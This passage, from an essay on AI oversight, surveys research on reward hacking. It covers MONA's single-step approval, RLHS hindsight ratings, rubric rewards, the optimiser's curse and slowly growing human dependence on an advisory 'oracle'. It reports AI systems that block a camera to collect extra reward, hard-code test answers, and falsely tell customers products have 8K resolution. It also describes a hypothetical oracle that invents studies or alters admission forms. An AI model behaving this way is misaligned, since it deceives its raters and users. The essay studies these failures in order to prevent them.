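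Filan asked Lindner why MONA didn't also produce trivial tests, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner answered that the rating model probably had a slight preference for more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had rated both kinds equally, MONA would have neither encouraged nor discouraged trivial tests, and the outcome would have depended on the existing tendencies of the model being trained. The team did not test this case. The experiment therefore shows that a weak judge can be good enough if its errors don't favour the first step of a trick.

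MONA did not stop the model from cheating within one step. The model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive to do this, but the researchers had to notice the problem and add the penalty themselves.

One experiment with longer tasks used a simulated four-by-four grid containing boxes and a hole. The designers want the system to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The system earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, with a limit of 50 moves. It can earn more by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view, then getting both boxes into the hole. The second box adds as many points as 100 moves would subtract, so this detour always increases the total reward if there is time for it.

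A system that planned many moves ahead learned to block the camera, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single box, as intended. The researchers calculated approval from how well each move served the designers' real aim, sometimes adding random errors. When the errors were large, a system that looked only one move ahead often failed, but the researchers could still find a longer planning horizon that gave good results without hacking.

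The approval in the grid world came from somebody who already knew the right behaviour. In a follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Heath (2026) used approval from a learned judge instead. Heath trained one program to predict the probability that a move would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

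| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned judge | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and ideal approval come from data the MONA team released. The last row comes from Heath's small pilot runs, most of which he did only once per setting. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. In roughly 88% of episodes, this system neither hacked nor completed the task, so, as Heath says, its record of no hacking may just mean that it had not learned to do much. His judge also needed examples labelled as hacking, which MONA was designed to do without. The pilot does not show whether an imperfect judge can teach a system to be useful without also teaching it to hack.

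### Rating advice after seeing how it turned out

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* against rating advice before its results are known. They argue that advice is only as good as the results of following it, so a person who rates it immediately is rating a prediction, which the advice itself shapes. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a system for making people too optimistic, whether by exaggerating good features or by leaving out bad ones. A judge who already knows the result does not have to predict it, so an optimistic description no longer helps the system.

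Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, shows a judge a plausible result of the advice before asking for a rating. A model of the world simulates what the user would do with the advice and what would follow. This spares real people the harm of bad advice during training. They acknowledge that the simulation may be wrong. But the simulator doesn't use the adviser's sales pitch to determine whether a product meets the customer's needs, so the adviser can't improve the simulated result by misleading the simulator.

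They tested this on a shopping assistant. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The shop has three options, each with a price and eight features. Only the assistant can see these details, so the customer has to ask. The customer then buys one option or leaves. The true value of the exchange is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the value is 0.5 if the customer pays twice as much as necessary.

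Liang and colleagues trained small language models from Meta as assistants. A larger one, with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, judged the service and simulated the results. For each type of product or service they collected 10,000 comparisons for training. These are the results for the smaller assistant, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method:

| When the judge rated the service | Average rating (−1 to 1) | True value to the customer |
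|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated result | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a result simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The lowest possible score is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, yet their ratings were almost perfect. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the version trained with simulated results truthfully answered that none did. Using the assistant's own small model as the simulator worked nearly as well as using a much better one. Training on immediate ratings also reduced the true value of advice about restaurants and online courses, while training on ratings given after simulated results increased it.

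The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, who each chose questions from a menu and read prepared replies from one of two trained assistants. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirements, rated the service again and decided whether to return the purchase.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on ratings after simulated results |
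|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, even though one assistant was much worse. A developer with only those ratings could not have told the assistants apart, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not have helped.

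Training on shopping with simulated results also seems to have made the assistant more truthful on other subjects. It averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for invented facts, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model and 0.43 after training with immediate ratings.

Liang and colleagues also prove that waiting longer brings a judge's comparison of two policies closer to the true one. If benefits can vary by at most 1 point a month, and each month counts 90% as much as the one before, the theorem allows an error of up to 2.5 points out of a possible 10 after a year, and 0.2 after three years. This supports judging in hindsight, but also shows that judging too early can miss later harm. A flu plan whose main harm appears in its fifth winter could earn a good hindsight reward based on its first.

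The shopping experiment is strong evidence that on-the-spot ratings can reward false promises, but weaker evidence that hindsight is the right remedy, because the judge in the hindsight condition also had better information. A judge with the shop's list of features could have caught the 8K lie before anyone bought a television, just as the reward models in the rerun of Wen and colleagues' study could check answers once they had the full story. Hindsight was also unusually safe in this experiment, because an assistant can influence which television a customer buys but can't change its resolution or how the customer checks it. A flu oracle can influence both the flu season and how hospitals record it.

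### Why neither reward is enough

Farquhar and colleagues respond that the shopping assistant's false promises are single-step reward hacking, and they would address this by giving judges better help. They argue that judging plans in hindsight encourages multi-step hacking, which is harder to detect and likely to be worse. A system has more ways to trick its overseers over ten steps than over one, and it can use its early steps to reach situations that no human understands. They therefore consider it safer to judge plans in foresight when systems are far more capable than people.

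The designers of an oracle therefore face a dilemma. If the panel rates plans in advance, the oracle gains by promising too much and hiding anything that would worry the panel. If the reward depends on results, empty promises earn nothing, but the oracle gains from any plan that improves the recorded result, including one that works by changing the record. In the flu example, the first reward favours the invented studies and the second favours the new forms.

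The choice should depend partly on how capable the oracle is. Hindsight was clearly better for the shopping assistant, because its lies did harm and it had no power to tamper with the outcome. Judging the plan beforehand might be better for an oracle that could design a country's health statistics. In their 2025 paper, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because the possible harm was still limited and developers could usually find and fix reward hacking. They proposed studying the method before stronger systems needed it.

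Using both rewards together doesn't solve the problem. The agency could take the lower of the two scores, so that a plan has to look good in October and turn out well by spring. The new forms would then score only 5, and the invented studies would fall to 15, the same as the honest estimate. But a plan that combined the forms with the invented studies could look excellent to the panel and still show a cut of 30% or more in the records, so it would beat the honest plan under this rule too. Something similar happened in the programming experiment, where the model under ordinary training also received ratings for its tests and learned to write tests that satisfied the rater and made the program easy to write.

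### When the judge uses a powerful simulator

Between pure foresight and pure hindsight, there are many ways for a judge to find out more about the future. Farquhar and colleagues arrange six of them roughly from safest to least safe. Applied to one step of the flu oracle's work, they are:

| How the panel arrives at its approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| It asks whether the step would help the panel finish the job itself | Rejects anything the panel could not carry out |
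| It predicts how useful the step will be if the oracle continues | The panel may be misled |
| It asks a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a benefit without explaining where it comes from |
| It finishes the job itself in a simulation and rates the result | The oracle may nudge the panel into completing a trick |
| It lets the oracle finish the job in a simulation | Rewards any trick that works in the simulation |
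| It lets the oracle finish the job in reality | The same as ordinary training |

The MONA researchers expect the second method to be the right one often, and they used it in their main experiments. Liang and colleagues' method is closest to the fourth, because a simulated customer takes the advice and acts on it. The order of the methods is partly conjecture, but the MONA researchers found that multi-step hacking returned when they calculated approval by letting a fixed system finish the task and scoring the result. Training still covered only one step at a time, but the approval now included the consequences that MONA had removed, which brought back the incentive to hack.

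This can also happen without a simulation, through a prediction market. Suppose the panel opens a market on next winter's recorded admissions. Traders read the plan for new admission forms, realise that hospitals will test fewer patients, and bet on a 30% drop. The panel sees the price and approves the plan, which it would have rated low on its own judgement. The traders were honest and accurate, but the panel had asked them only about the recorded number, not why it would fall.

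The MONA team seems to have had conflicting views about this. They listed a prediction market among the acceptable sources of approval in their forum post, but warned of the problem just described in the paper. When a commenter raised it, one of the researchers agreed that with a market it would no longer be accurate to say that individual people understand the strategy.

In his interview with Lindner, Filan pointed out that more knowledge can make a judge worse before it makes the judge better. A panel won't reward the new forms if it sees no benefit in them, or if it sees both the benefit and how it arises. The danger is a panel that correctly expects lower numbers but doesn't see why. Lindner thought this was unlikely when a person imagines the consequences unaided, because someone who can predict the result will usually also notice a bad way of reaching it.

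Filan suggested an exception that is especially relevant to an adviser, in which the AI system proposes handing the task to something else that pursues a target, such as another program or a company. The flu oracle could recommend a contractor who is paid for every reduction in recorded admissions. The panel can confidently predict that the contractor will hit the target, but not how. Lindner accepted that approving such a plan in effect gives the outcome reward early, and said the team had no general method for designing an approval that avoids this.

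One remaining advantage of simulated results over real ones is that a plan can't earn a reward by changing hospital paperwork if the simulation leaves that paperwork out. But an oracle trained on simulated results will come to favour plans for which the simulation is too optimistic. Liang and colleagues keep the oracle's arguments for its plan away from the simulator, which prevents persuasion but doesn't stop training from selecting plans that happen to benefit from the simulator's mistakes.

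A judge can safely look a little way ahead, though. In the comments on the forum post, Rohin Shah, one of the MONA researchers, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the screen that appears right after each action. This would catch simple errors, such as clicking on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page. Likewise, the flu panel could ask to see the letter to parents before approving the campaign that would send it.

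### How large a step to judge

MONA's protection depends on what counts as one step. If the oracle writes a complete ten-year vaccination strategy and the panel gives it a single rating, the whole strategy is one step. Any trick inside it is single-step reward hacking, which MONA does not prevent. If the panel rates each month's instructions separately, a trick that takes two months to work gets no reward in the first month unless the panel likes the first part of it.

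Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as an overseer can accurately evaluate, but safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage. In the interview, Lindner added that a single step should be too small to set up a plan from which people couldn't recover. As an example, he said developers could let an agent work on a research task for an hour and judge whether it has a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the final result. Better tools for checking the work would allow longer steps.

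With smaller steps, the panel has to give more ratings, and it is harder to tell how much one month's instructions contribute to a ten-year strategy. Steps that each look harmless can also add up to something harmful, like the two halves of a message from a pair of low-bandwidth oracles. MONA doesn't check for such combinations, although it doesn't reward the oracle for them.

Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task by counting the real rewards for the next few steps and adding the overseer's approval for everything after that. In the grid world, looking further ahead generally improved performance but also made hacking more common. However, looking further ahead doesn't always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which a system that looks one step ahead scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91,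 because the better-looking second step leads to a much worse third.

### When a good plan surprises its judge

Under foresight approval, the panel rejects plans that would work but whose point it can't see, like the odd timetable. Christiano gave 80,000 Hours the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with a physics argument nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because they don't understand it and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do.

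The standard example of a good surprise is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled top players at first but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing it, because human judges would not have foreseen its value.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this conceded too much. Human players would not have chosen move 37, but Lee didn't dismiss it when he returned to the board, and commentators soon began to see the point. A system trained on the approval of strong players might therefore have learned it. Some of the new openings that Go programs discovered are harder to appreciate, but Filan thought that looking about ten moves ahead is often enough to see their value, in a game that typically lasts about 200 moves. He proposed training a Go program on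 the judgement of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. This would show, at least in Go, how much is lost by judging moves before their results are known.

Lindner expects systems trained this way to considerably surpass their judges, because people can recognise many good ideas they would never have had. He often reads a student's research proposal and thinks somebody should definitely do it, though he would not have come up with it himself. But he is judging these proposals before anyone has tried them, so his example is evidence of what experts approve of and only indirect evidence of what works.

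The Go example also makes surprising moves look safer than they are in other settings. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins more games is a good move. With the flu plans, the odd timetable and the new forms both looked unpromising in October, and both would show a large fall in recorded admissions by spring. A reward based on the records can't distinguish them, so if tricks are easier to find than discoveries, training will mostly produce tricks.

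The agency could give surprising plans a chance without rewarding the oracle for their results. It could try the timetable in two districts and show the panel what happened, but keep the oracle's reward at the panel's original low rating. The oracle would then gain nothing on that plan from distorting the trial. But the panel would rate similar plans more highly afterwards, so later training would reward whatever had made the trial look successful. The panel would need evidence that the plan couldn't easily distort, such as blood tests from a random sample of residents, before letting a good result change its mind.

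## Why judges reward wishful ideas

A panel that looked up the invented studies in the flu example would have found that they didn't exist. But a plan can earn a rating it doesn't deserve without containing a false sentence. Suppose the oracle proposes persuading 95% of parents to have their children vaccinated by November, and explains that this would halve flu admissions. The explanation may be correct, but the region has never vaccinated more than half its children, and nobody on the panel asks how likely 95% is.

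The vaccination plan is a wishful idea, a proposal that earns a high rating for the result it describes, although its chance of reaching that result is poor or unexamined. It leaves out how often such plans work, so checking its facts would not reveal the problem. It contains no lies, no factual errors that better records could correct, and no flattery of the judge, such as praise for the panel's last campaign.

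A wishful idea is different from a bold one. A plan with a one-in-ten chance of working can be the best choice if the panel knows the odds and success would be valuable enough.

### Rating the result and neglecting the odds

Suppose the vaccination plan has a 10% chance of halving admissions and otherwise achieves nothing, so its expected cut is 5%. A more modest plan has an 80% chance of cutting admissions by 15%, so its expected cut is 12%. A panel that rates plans only by the result they describe gives the first plan 50 and the second 15.

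The panel can make this mistake even if it gives the odds some weight. If it multiplies each promised cut by the square root of its chance of success, the vaccination plan scores 15.8 and the dull one 13.4. Training on these ratings would teach the oracle to promise more, even when the larger promise is much less likely to come true.

Ratings of research ideas suggest that experts do something similar. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 79 researchers to rate ideas for new ways of prompting language models, without telling them which ideas came from experts and which from an AI system. Overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but only 0.10 with feasibility. Feasibility scores varied about as much as the others, so a lack of variation does not explain the weak correlation. The reviewers did care whether a method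 would work, since overall scores correlated at 0.64 with expected effectiveness, but that expectation may itself have been wishful.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), points the other way. It collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists, who judged AI-written hypotheses based on their own papers. Their rating of how likely a hypothesis was to be true had the most influence on whether they wanted to pursue it, with a weight of 0.31, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. These scientists were considering how to spend their own time, and the survey made them rate the probability. Either could have made them think about the odds, so how much judges neglect the odds may depend on what they have to decide and what they are asked to rate.

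Developers usually train on the verdicts of language models, which seem to be worse at spotting wishful ideas. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), 12 leading models approved an average of 74% of unsound research proposals. *Ideation Arena* (2026) compared 14 model judges with human experts and found that the two groups agreed least about feasibility, the score most useful for catching a wishful idea.

Judges also respond to wording, which makes the problem worse. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 600 scientific ideas in various styles. When a strong idea in plain words competed with a weak one in grand or overconfident words, the model judge preferred the strong idea only 55% of the time. A helper model that pointed out the stylistic tricks raised this to 90%, so at least some of the weakness can be fixed.

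### The optimiser's curse

Now suppose the panel considers the odds properly and makes only random errors, rating ideas too high as often as too low. The idea it rates highest will still tend to be worse than its rating, because an idea is more likely to come top if the panel has overrated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect. In its illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero and the rating errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest rating is 0.85 on average.

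Real ideas also differ in value. Suppose the oracle proposes 20 ideas whose true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the rating errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The ratings then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top idea gets a rating of about 2.64. To find what it is worth, multiply by the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences:

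expected value = rating × σ_v² / (σ_v² + σ_e²),

where σ_v is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors. Here the share is one half, so the top idea is worth about 1.32.

The panel has still chosen sensibly, because an idea picked at random would be worth 0 on average. The curse is worse when some ideas are harder to rate than others. Suppose ten ideas are familiar and ten are unfamiliar, and the true values in both groups have a standard deviation of 1.

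| Group | Standard deviation of rating errors | Average rating of the group's top idea | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 |
| Unfamiliar | 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 |

The panel would usually pick an unfamiliar idea and get about half the value. Unfamiliar ideas are no worse on average, but their ratings are more spread out. They therefore fill most of the top and bottom places, and the panel chooses only from the top.

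A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label that reads 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by almost 20, and one reads 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

Random errors in ratings average out over the course of training, but recurring errors don't, such as the score of 10 that the misleading chart always received. A panel that overrates one plan for a vaccination app will probably overrate the next one too, so the oracle will learn to propose more plans for such apps.

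### Asking for a plan that succeeded

Wishful ideas can also arise before any judge sees them. A language model trained on records of past campaigns can complete a document that begins "The following plan halved flu admissions". This looks like a clever way to get good plans, but the model is predicting which plan would appear in such a document, not which plan would be most likely to work. By Bayes' rule,

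P(plan | success) is proportional to P(success | plan) × P(plan).

Suppose agencies try a sound plan in 10% of cases, and it succeeds half the time. In the other 90%, they try a rash plan, which succeeds 10% of the time. The sound plan then succeeds in 5% of all cases and the rash plan in 9%, so 64% of the successes come from the rash plan.

An agency that followed the model's suggestion would succeed about 24% of the time. That is better than the 14% it would get by copying a randomly chosen agency, but less than half the success rate of always using the sound plan. A judge who asks whether a proposal resembles past successes makes the same mistake, because most past successes came from rash plans.

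Asking for a more impressive success can make this worse. Suppose the rash plan cuts admissions by 80% once in a hundred attempts, and the sound plan once in a thousand. Then about 99% of the plans that achieve such a cut are rash.

Researchers call the general approach planning as inference, because the planner assumes that the goal was reached and infers which actions led to it. It is well known to be optimistic in uncertain settings. If the rash plan works only when a new vaccine arrives in September, every record of its success will include a September delivery. The model will therefore tend to write the delivery into the plan as if the agency could arrange it, and may leave out what to do if the vaccine is late.

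The remedy is to estimate how likely each plan is to succeed if the agency follows it, and choose the one with the best chance. This requires records of failures as well as successes. If agencies publish only successes, each plan will appear to work every time.

### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested whether the earlier ratings of research ideas held up. They randomly assigned 43 ideas, 24 from the AI system and 19 from human experts, to researchers working on the same topics. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. New reviewers then scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas came from.

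| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell significantly further than the human ideas on all four scores. They also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. The AI ideas rated most exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting than the other AI ideas afterwards.

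The researchers had changed details of the experiments but not the proposed methods. In six AI projects they replaced a planned study with human participants with a cheaper automatic evaluation, but excluding those projects did not change the conclusions. The reviewers' comments provide a better explanation. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Afterwards, almost all of them considered the actual results, and many noticed missing comparisons or high costs.

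This is fairly direct evidence that judges neglect the odds. The optimiser's curse may also have contributed, because the AI system in the 2024 study generated 4,000 candidates on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a model or a researcher picked the best. But picking the best would inflate the reviewers' scores only if the reviewers shared the picker's errors, and the model's rankings agreed with the reviewers' only slightly more often than chance. Choosing ideas for their high review scores can't explain the drop, because the 2025 study assigned ideas at random.

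All the ideas were about prompting, and the AI system used a model from 2024, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to current models. The reviewers were people, so their habit of assuming success has less reason to have changed.

### Training on rubrics

Carrying out every plan during training would be slow and expensive, so developers often reward plans using a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of thousands of published papers. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write plans for these goals. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans against the criteria, which the model writing the plans had no access to. The reward was the fraction of criteria that a plan met, with a penalty for exceeding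 750 words.

For each of 100 goals, machine learning experts compared plans a model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and expected them to lead to better results 73.4% of the time. But they judged these plans more feasible, meaning freer of unnecessary steps and complexity, only 36.4% of the time.

Nobody carried out the plans, so the 73.4% figure reflects experts' predictions, and similar predictions in the execution study were too optimistic about the AI ideas. The experts also judged which plan would do better "if implemented to the word", which meant setting aside how hard it would be to implement. The results show that training made the plans more thorough and more appealing to experts, but not that it made them more likely to work.

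The grader's errors also affected the plans. Its scores kept rising throughout training, but after about 120 steps a stronger model no longer rated the plans as improving. On cost and effort, the grader rated the plans as getting better while the stronger model rated them as getting worse. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of the plan-writing model from step 100. They point out that developers training the most capable model would have no stronger one to check the grader against and would need human experts.

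Even a better grader would not remove the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's answers after training beat its earlier ones when strong judges applied the rubric, but lost when similar judges compared them without it. The rubric rewarded covering many points and did less to penalise wordiness, irrelevance and factual drift. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that quality on unfamiliar tasks rises and then falls during rubric-based training, and tries to prevent the fall by leaving out some criteria at random.

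A plan can also earn marks by paraphrasing the goal if the goal and the criteria come from the same part of a paper. To reduce this, *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the goals from each paper's aims and background, and the criteria from its methods and experiments. This lowered the share of criteria revealed by the goal to 3.7%, compared with 11.9% to 34.1% in existing datasets.

These changes make marks harder to earn without doing the work, but a rubric still can't test whether an untried plan will succeed. Rubrics based on published papers also mostly describe projects that went well enough to publish, and many failed projects may have looked the same.

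Rewarding predicted impact is riskier still. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) describes a model trained to produce ideas that score high on a learned reward for impact. Every evaluator preferred its ideas to those of the untrained model. But the evaluators judged impact from the text, so a model that had learned to claim greater impact could have produced the same result.

### Training on what works

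A computer can carry out some research ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that turns written ideas into code, runs the experiments and returns a score. The two tasks were to train a small language model faster and to find a better way of training a model to do mathematics. They used the scores to train another model to propose ideas. An idea scored zero if its code failed.

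The average idea improved with training. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds. But the best idea in each round, which matters most to a researcher looking for a discovery, showed no clear improvement.

The model had learned to propose safer ideas. On the other task, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round either replaced one standard component with another or averaged saved versions of the network. In the last round, 119 of the 128 ideas made one of these two simple changes. The model also reasoned for less time before answering, probably because longer reasoning led to more complicated ideas, whose code failed more often.

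Training can favour simple changes over ambitious ones because it maximises average reward. Suppose a simple change runs successfully 95% of the time and gives an accuracy of 48%, while an ambitious method runs 30% of the time and gives 60%. If failed runs earn zero, the average rewards are 0.456 and 0.18, so training favours the simple change. But if failures were independent, a laboratory that could try 20 versions of the ambitious method and keep the best would have a better than 99.9% chance of getting at least one to work.

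Searching for the best idea gave better results than training for a high average. Using the same system for running experiments, Si and colleagues repeatedly showed models their most successful earlier ideas and asked for new ones. On the mathematics task, the best idea reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the standard method and 68.8% for the best solution by a student in a Stanford course. The comparison with training isn't entirely fair, because the search used stronger models. The 69.4% is also probably a little too high, because it was the best score among 500 ideas tested on the same problems.

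*REI* (2026) reports a similar narrowing in research on recommender systems, where reinforcement learning concentrated a model's ideas on a few kinds of method. Small changes to the training objective can improve results immediately and so earn a reward, while modelling each user's separate interests may improve results only after several rounds of work.

### Remedies and their effect on bold ideas

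Rewards based on impressions favour ideas that promise too much. Switching to rewards based on average results can favour ideas that attempt too little, so a remedy for wishful ideas has to avoid rejecting bold ones that are worth the risk. Suppose a bold flu plan has a 25% chance of cutting hospital admissions by 60%, an expected cut of 15%. A safe plan has a 90% chance of cutting them by 12%, an expected cut of 10.8%. If the agency can tolerate a failure, it should choose the bold plan.

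The simplest remedy is to have the panel rate the value of success and the chance of success separately, then multiply them. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) similarly recommends keeping judgements of novelty and feasibility separate. The second rating has to be the chance that the project achieves the promised result, because a feasible project can still achieve nothing.

This puts bold plans at a disadvantage if judges mistake unfamiliarity for a low chance of success. If the bold plan gets a 15% chance from the panel instead of 25%, its score falls to 9 and the safe plan wins. Bao and colleagues found that scientists gave higher probabilities to hypotheses that resembled their own. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) notes that experts in the prompting study tended to rate more novel ideas as less feasible, although the correlation reported there is only −0.07. Multiplication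 can also give bold plans scores that are too high. A panel that never gives a plan less than a 1% chance will overrate one that promises to end flu forever.

The agency could instead ask the oracle for the probability and score its answer once the result is known. This discourages exaggeration, but an oracle rewarded only for accuracy would favour whichever plan is easier to predict, as with the two flu campaigns. Here, that is the safe plan. The reward must therefore also depend on how much the chosen plan achieves, as it does when an adviser has a stake in the outcome.

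Models can already predict research results to some extent. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a small model trained to pick the better-performing of two ideas. It chose correctly 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. But its examples came from a public collection of benchmark results, where ideas that never worked are unlikely to appear. The system in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) achieved 63.6% accuracy on unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, but there were only 35 of these. Choosing the better of two ideas is also easier than estimating how likely one is to work.

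Small trials can supply some of the missing evidence. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari et al., 2026) studied an AI research agent that proposed 15 candidate solutions at a time but could fully test only one. Choosing at random gave an average score of 0.684, where 1 matches the best published results. The average rose to 0.711 when a language model chose, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Fully testing all 15 and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the model with pilots achieved most of the possible gain over random choice.

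Trying some randomly chosen plans would reveal which ones the panel underrates, just as it exposes an oracle's lies about rejected options. But a small sample can make a bold approach look hopeless. If five districts each try a plan with a 25% chance of success, there is about a 24% chance that all five will fail. Pilots also understate the benefits of plans that work only on a large scale. Vaccinating the children in one school may do little for hospital admissions, even if vaccinating every child in the city would greatly reduce them.

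Smith and Winkler propose moving ratings towards the average, and moving less reliable ratings further. If the 20 ideas are equally hard to rate, this lowers the top rating from 2.64 to 1.32 but leaves the order unchanged. With the familiar and unfamiliar ideas, the top familiar rating falls from 1.72 to 1.38 and the top unfamiliar one from 3.44 to 0.69, so the panel picks the familiar idea instead.

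The correction can also rank an excellent unfamiliar idea too low. If an unfamiliar idea is worth 3 and rated 3, the correction lowers its rating to 0.6. A familiar idea rated 1 drops only to 0.8 and wins. This is right on average if unfamiliar ideas vary in value as much as familiar ones. But if the true values of unfamiliar ideas have a standard deviation of 2, the excellent idea's rating should drop only to 1.5, and it would still win. Commenters on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is often unclear what to assume about the true values. One suggested examining the most promising options more closely before choosing. For example, a second panel could rate the winner without seeing the first panel's score. If the two panels' errors were independent, the new rating would be right on average, and the agency would not have to mark down every unfamiliar idea.

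The agency could also pay critics to find the step most likely to fail. A plan can't be more likely to succeed than its weakest necessary step, so a critic could show that the plan is wishful by showing that no region has come close to vaccinating 95% of its children. To discourage critics from inventing flaws, the agency could ask them for the probability that the step will work and score that forecast whenever someone tries the step.

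A bold plan nearly always has an obvious weak step, so a panel that rejects any plan with a weak step will reject good gambles too. *SoundnessBench* reports a similar effect when researchers told model judges to be much stricter. The judges approved fewer bad proposals but rejected many more good ones. A plan with no obvious weak step can also be a worse bet. If it has ten steps that each have an independent 90% chance of working, it will succeed only about 35% of the time. If success would cut admissions by 30%, its expected cut is about 10.5%, compared with 15% for the bold plan. The panel should therefore use the critic's estimate to calculate the whole plan's chance of success, and weigh that against the value of success.

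## Slow growth in human dependence and in the oracle's influence

The health agency's panel could judge the odds correctly, approve only good flu plans, and still find after ten years that nobody on the staff can plan for a winter without the oracle. The panel would have rated every plan correctly, but its ratings would not have reflected how years of the oracle's answers change the people who read them.

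### How good approvals can add up to a bad decade

The argument that approval keeps the agency safe runs as follows.

1. The panel reads every plan and can reject any of them.
2. It approves a plan only if the agency will do better with it than without it.
3. If every step leaves the agency better off, all the steps together do too.
4. So after ten years of approved plans, the agency is better off than if it had never used the oracle.

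The steps add up in this way only if the panel counts every lasting effect of a plan and always compares the plan with the same alternative. In the tenth year, the alternative is whatever the staff can still do by themselves, and nine years of earlier plans have changed what they can do.

In an example with invented numbers, the staff's own plans would initially cut flu admissions by 10% and the oracle's by 12%. Each year of relying on the oracle removes 5% of the staff's remaining ability to write and check plans, so about 60% is left after ten years (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The oracle's plans also get slightly worse each year because the staff catch fewer of its mistakes.

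| Cut in flu admissions | At the start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle's plan | 12% | 10% | 8% |
| The plan the staff could write by then | 10% | 7.7% | 6% |
| The plan they could write if they had never used the oracle | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The panel is right to approve the oracle's plan every year, because that plan always beats the one the staff could write. By the end, though, the agency gets an 8% cut when it could have had 10% by never using the oracle. To avoid this, the panel would have had to count the staff's future loss of skill against the first plans.

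The loss is also hard to notice. Suppose the panel finds 90% of the serious flaws in a plan at first, 85.5% a year later, and 54% after ten years. Someone testing the panel by planting flaws in plans would need about 830 flaws per test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop after one year, but only about 20 per test to detect the drop after ten. If the oracle gives one answer a week, each answer removes about a tenth of one percent of the staff's ability, which no judge could see. A guardrail that compares each answer with a threshold, like the Scientist AI's, would miss it too.

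### Reliance, lost judgement and lost power

Losing a skill is often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A driver without that skill can still see that the GPS has led to the wrong town. Similarly, the agency's staff can reasonably rely on the oracle to add up admissions if they would notice a badly wrong total and could do the sum another way.

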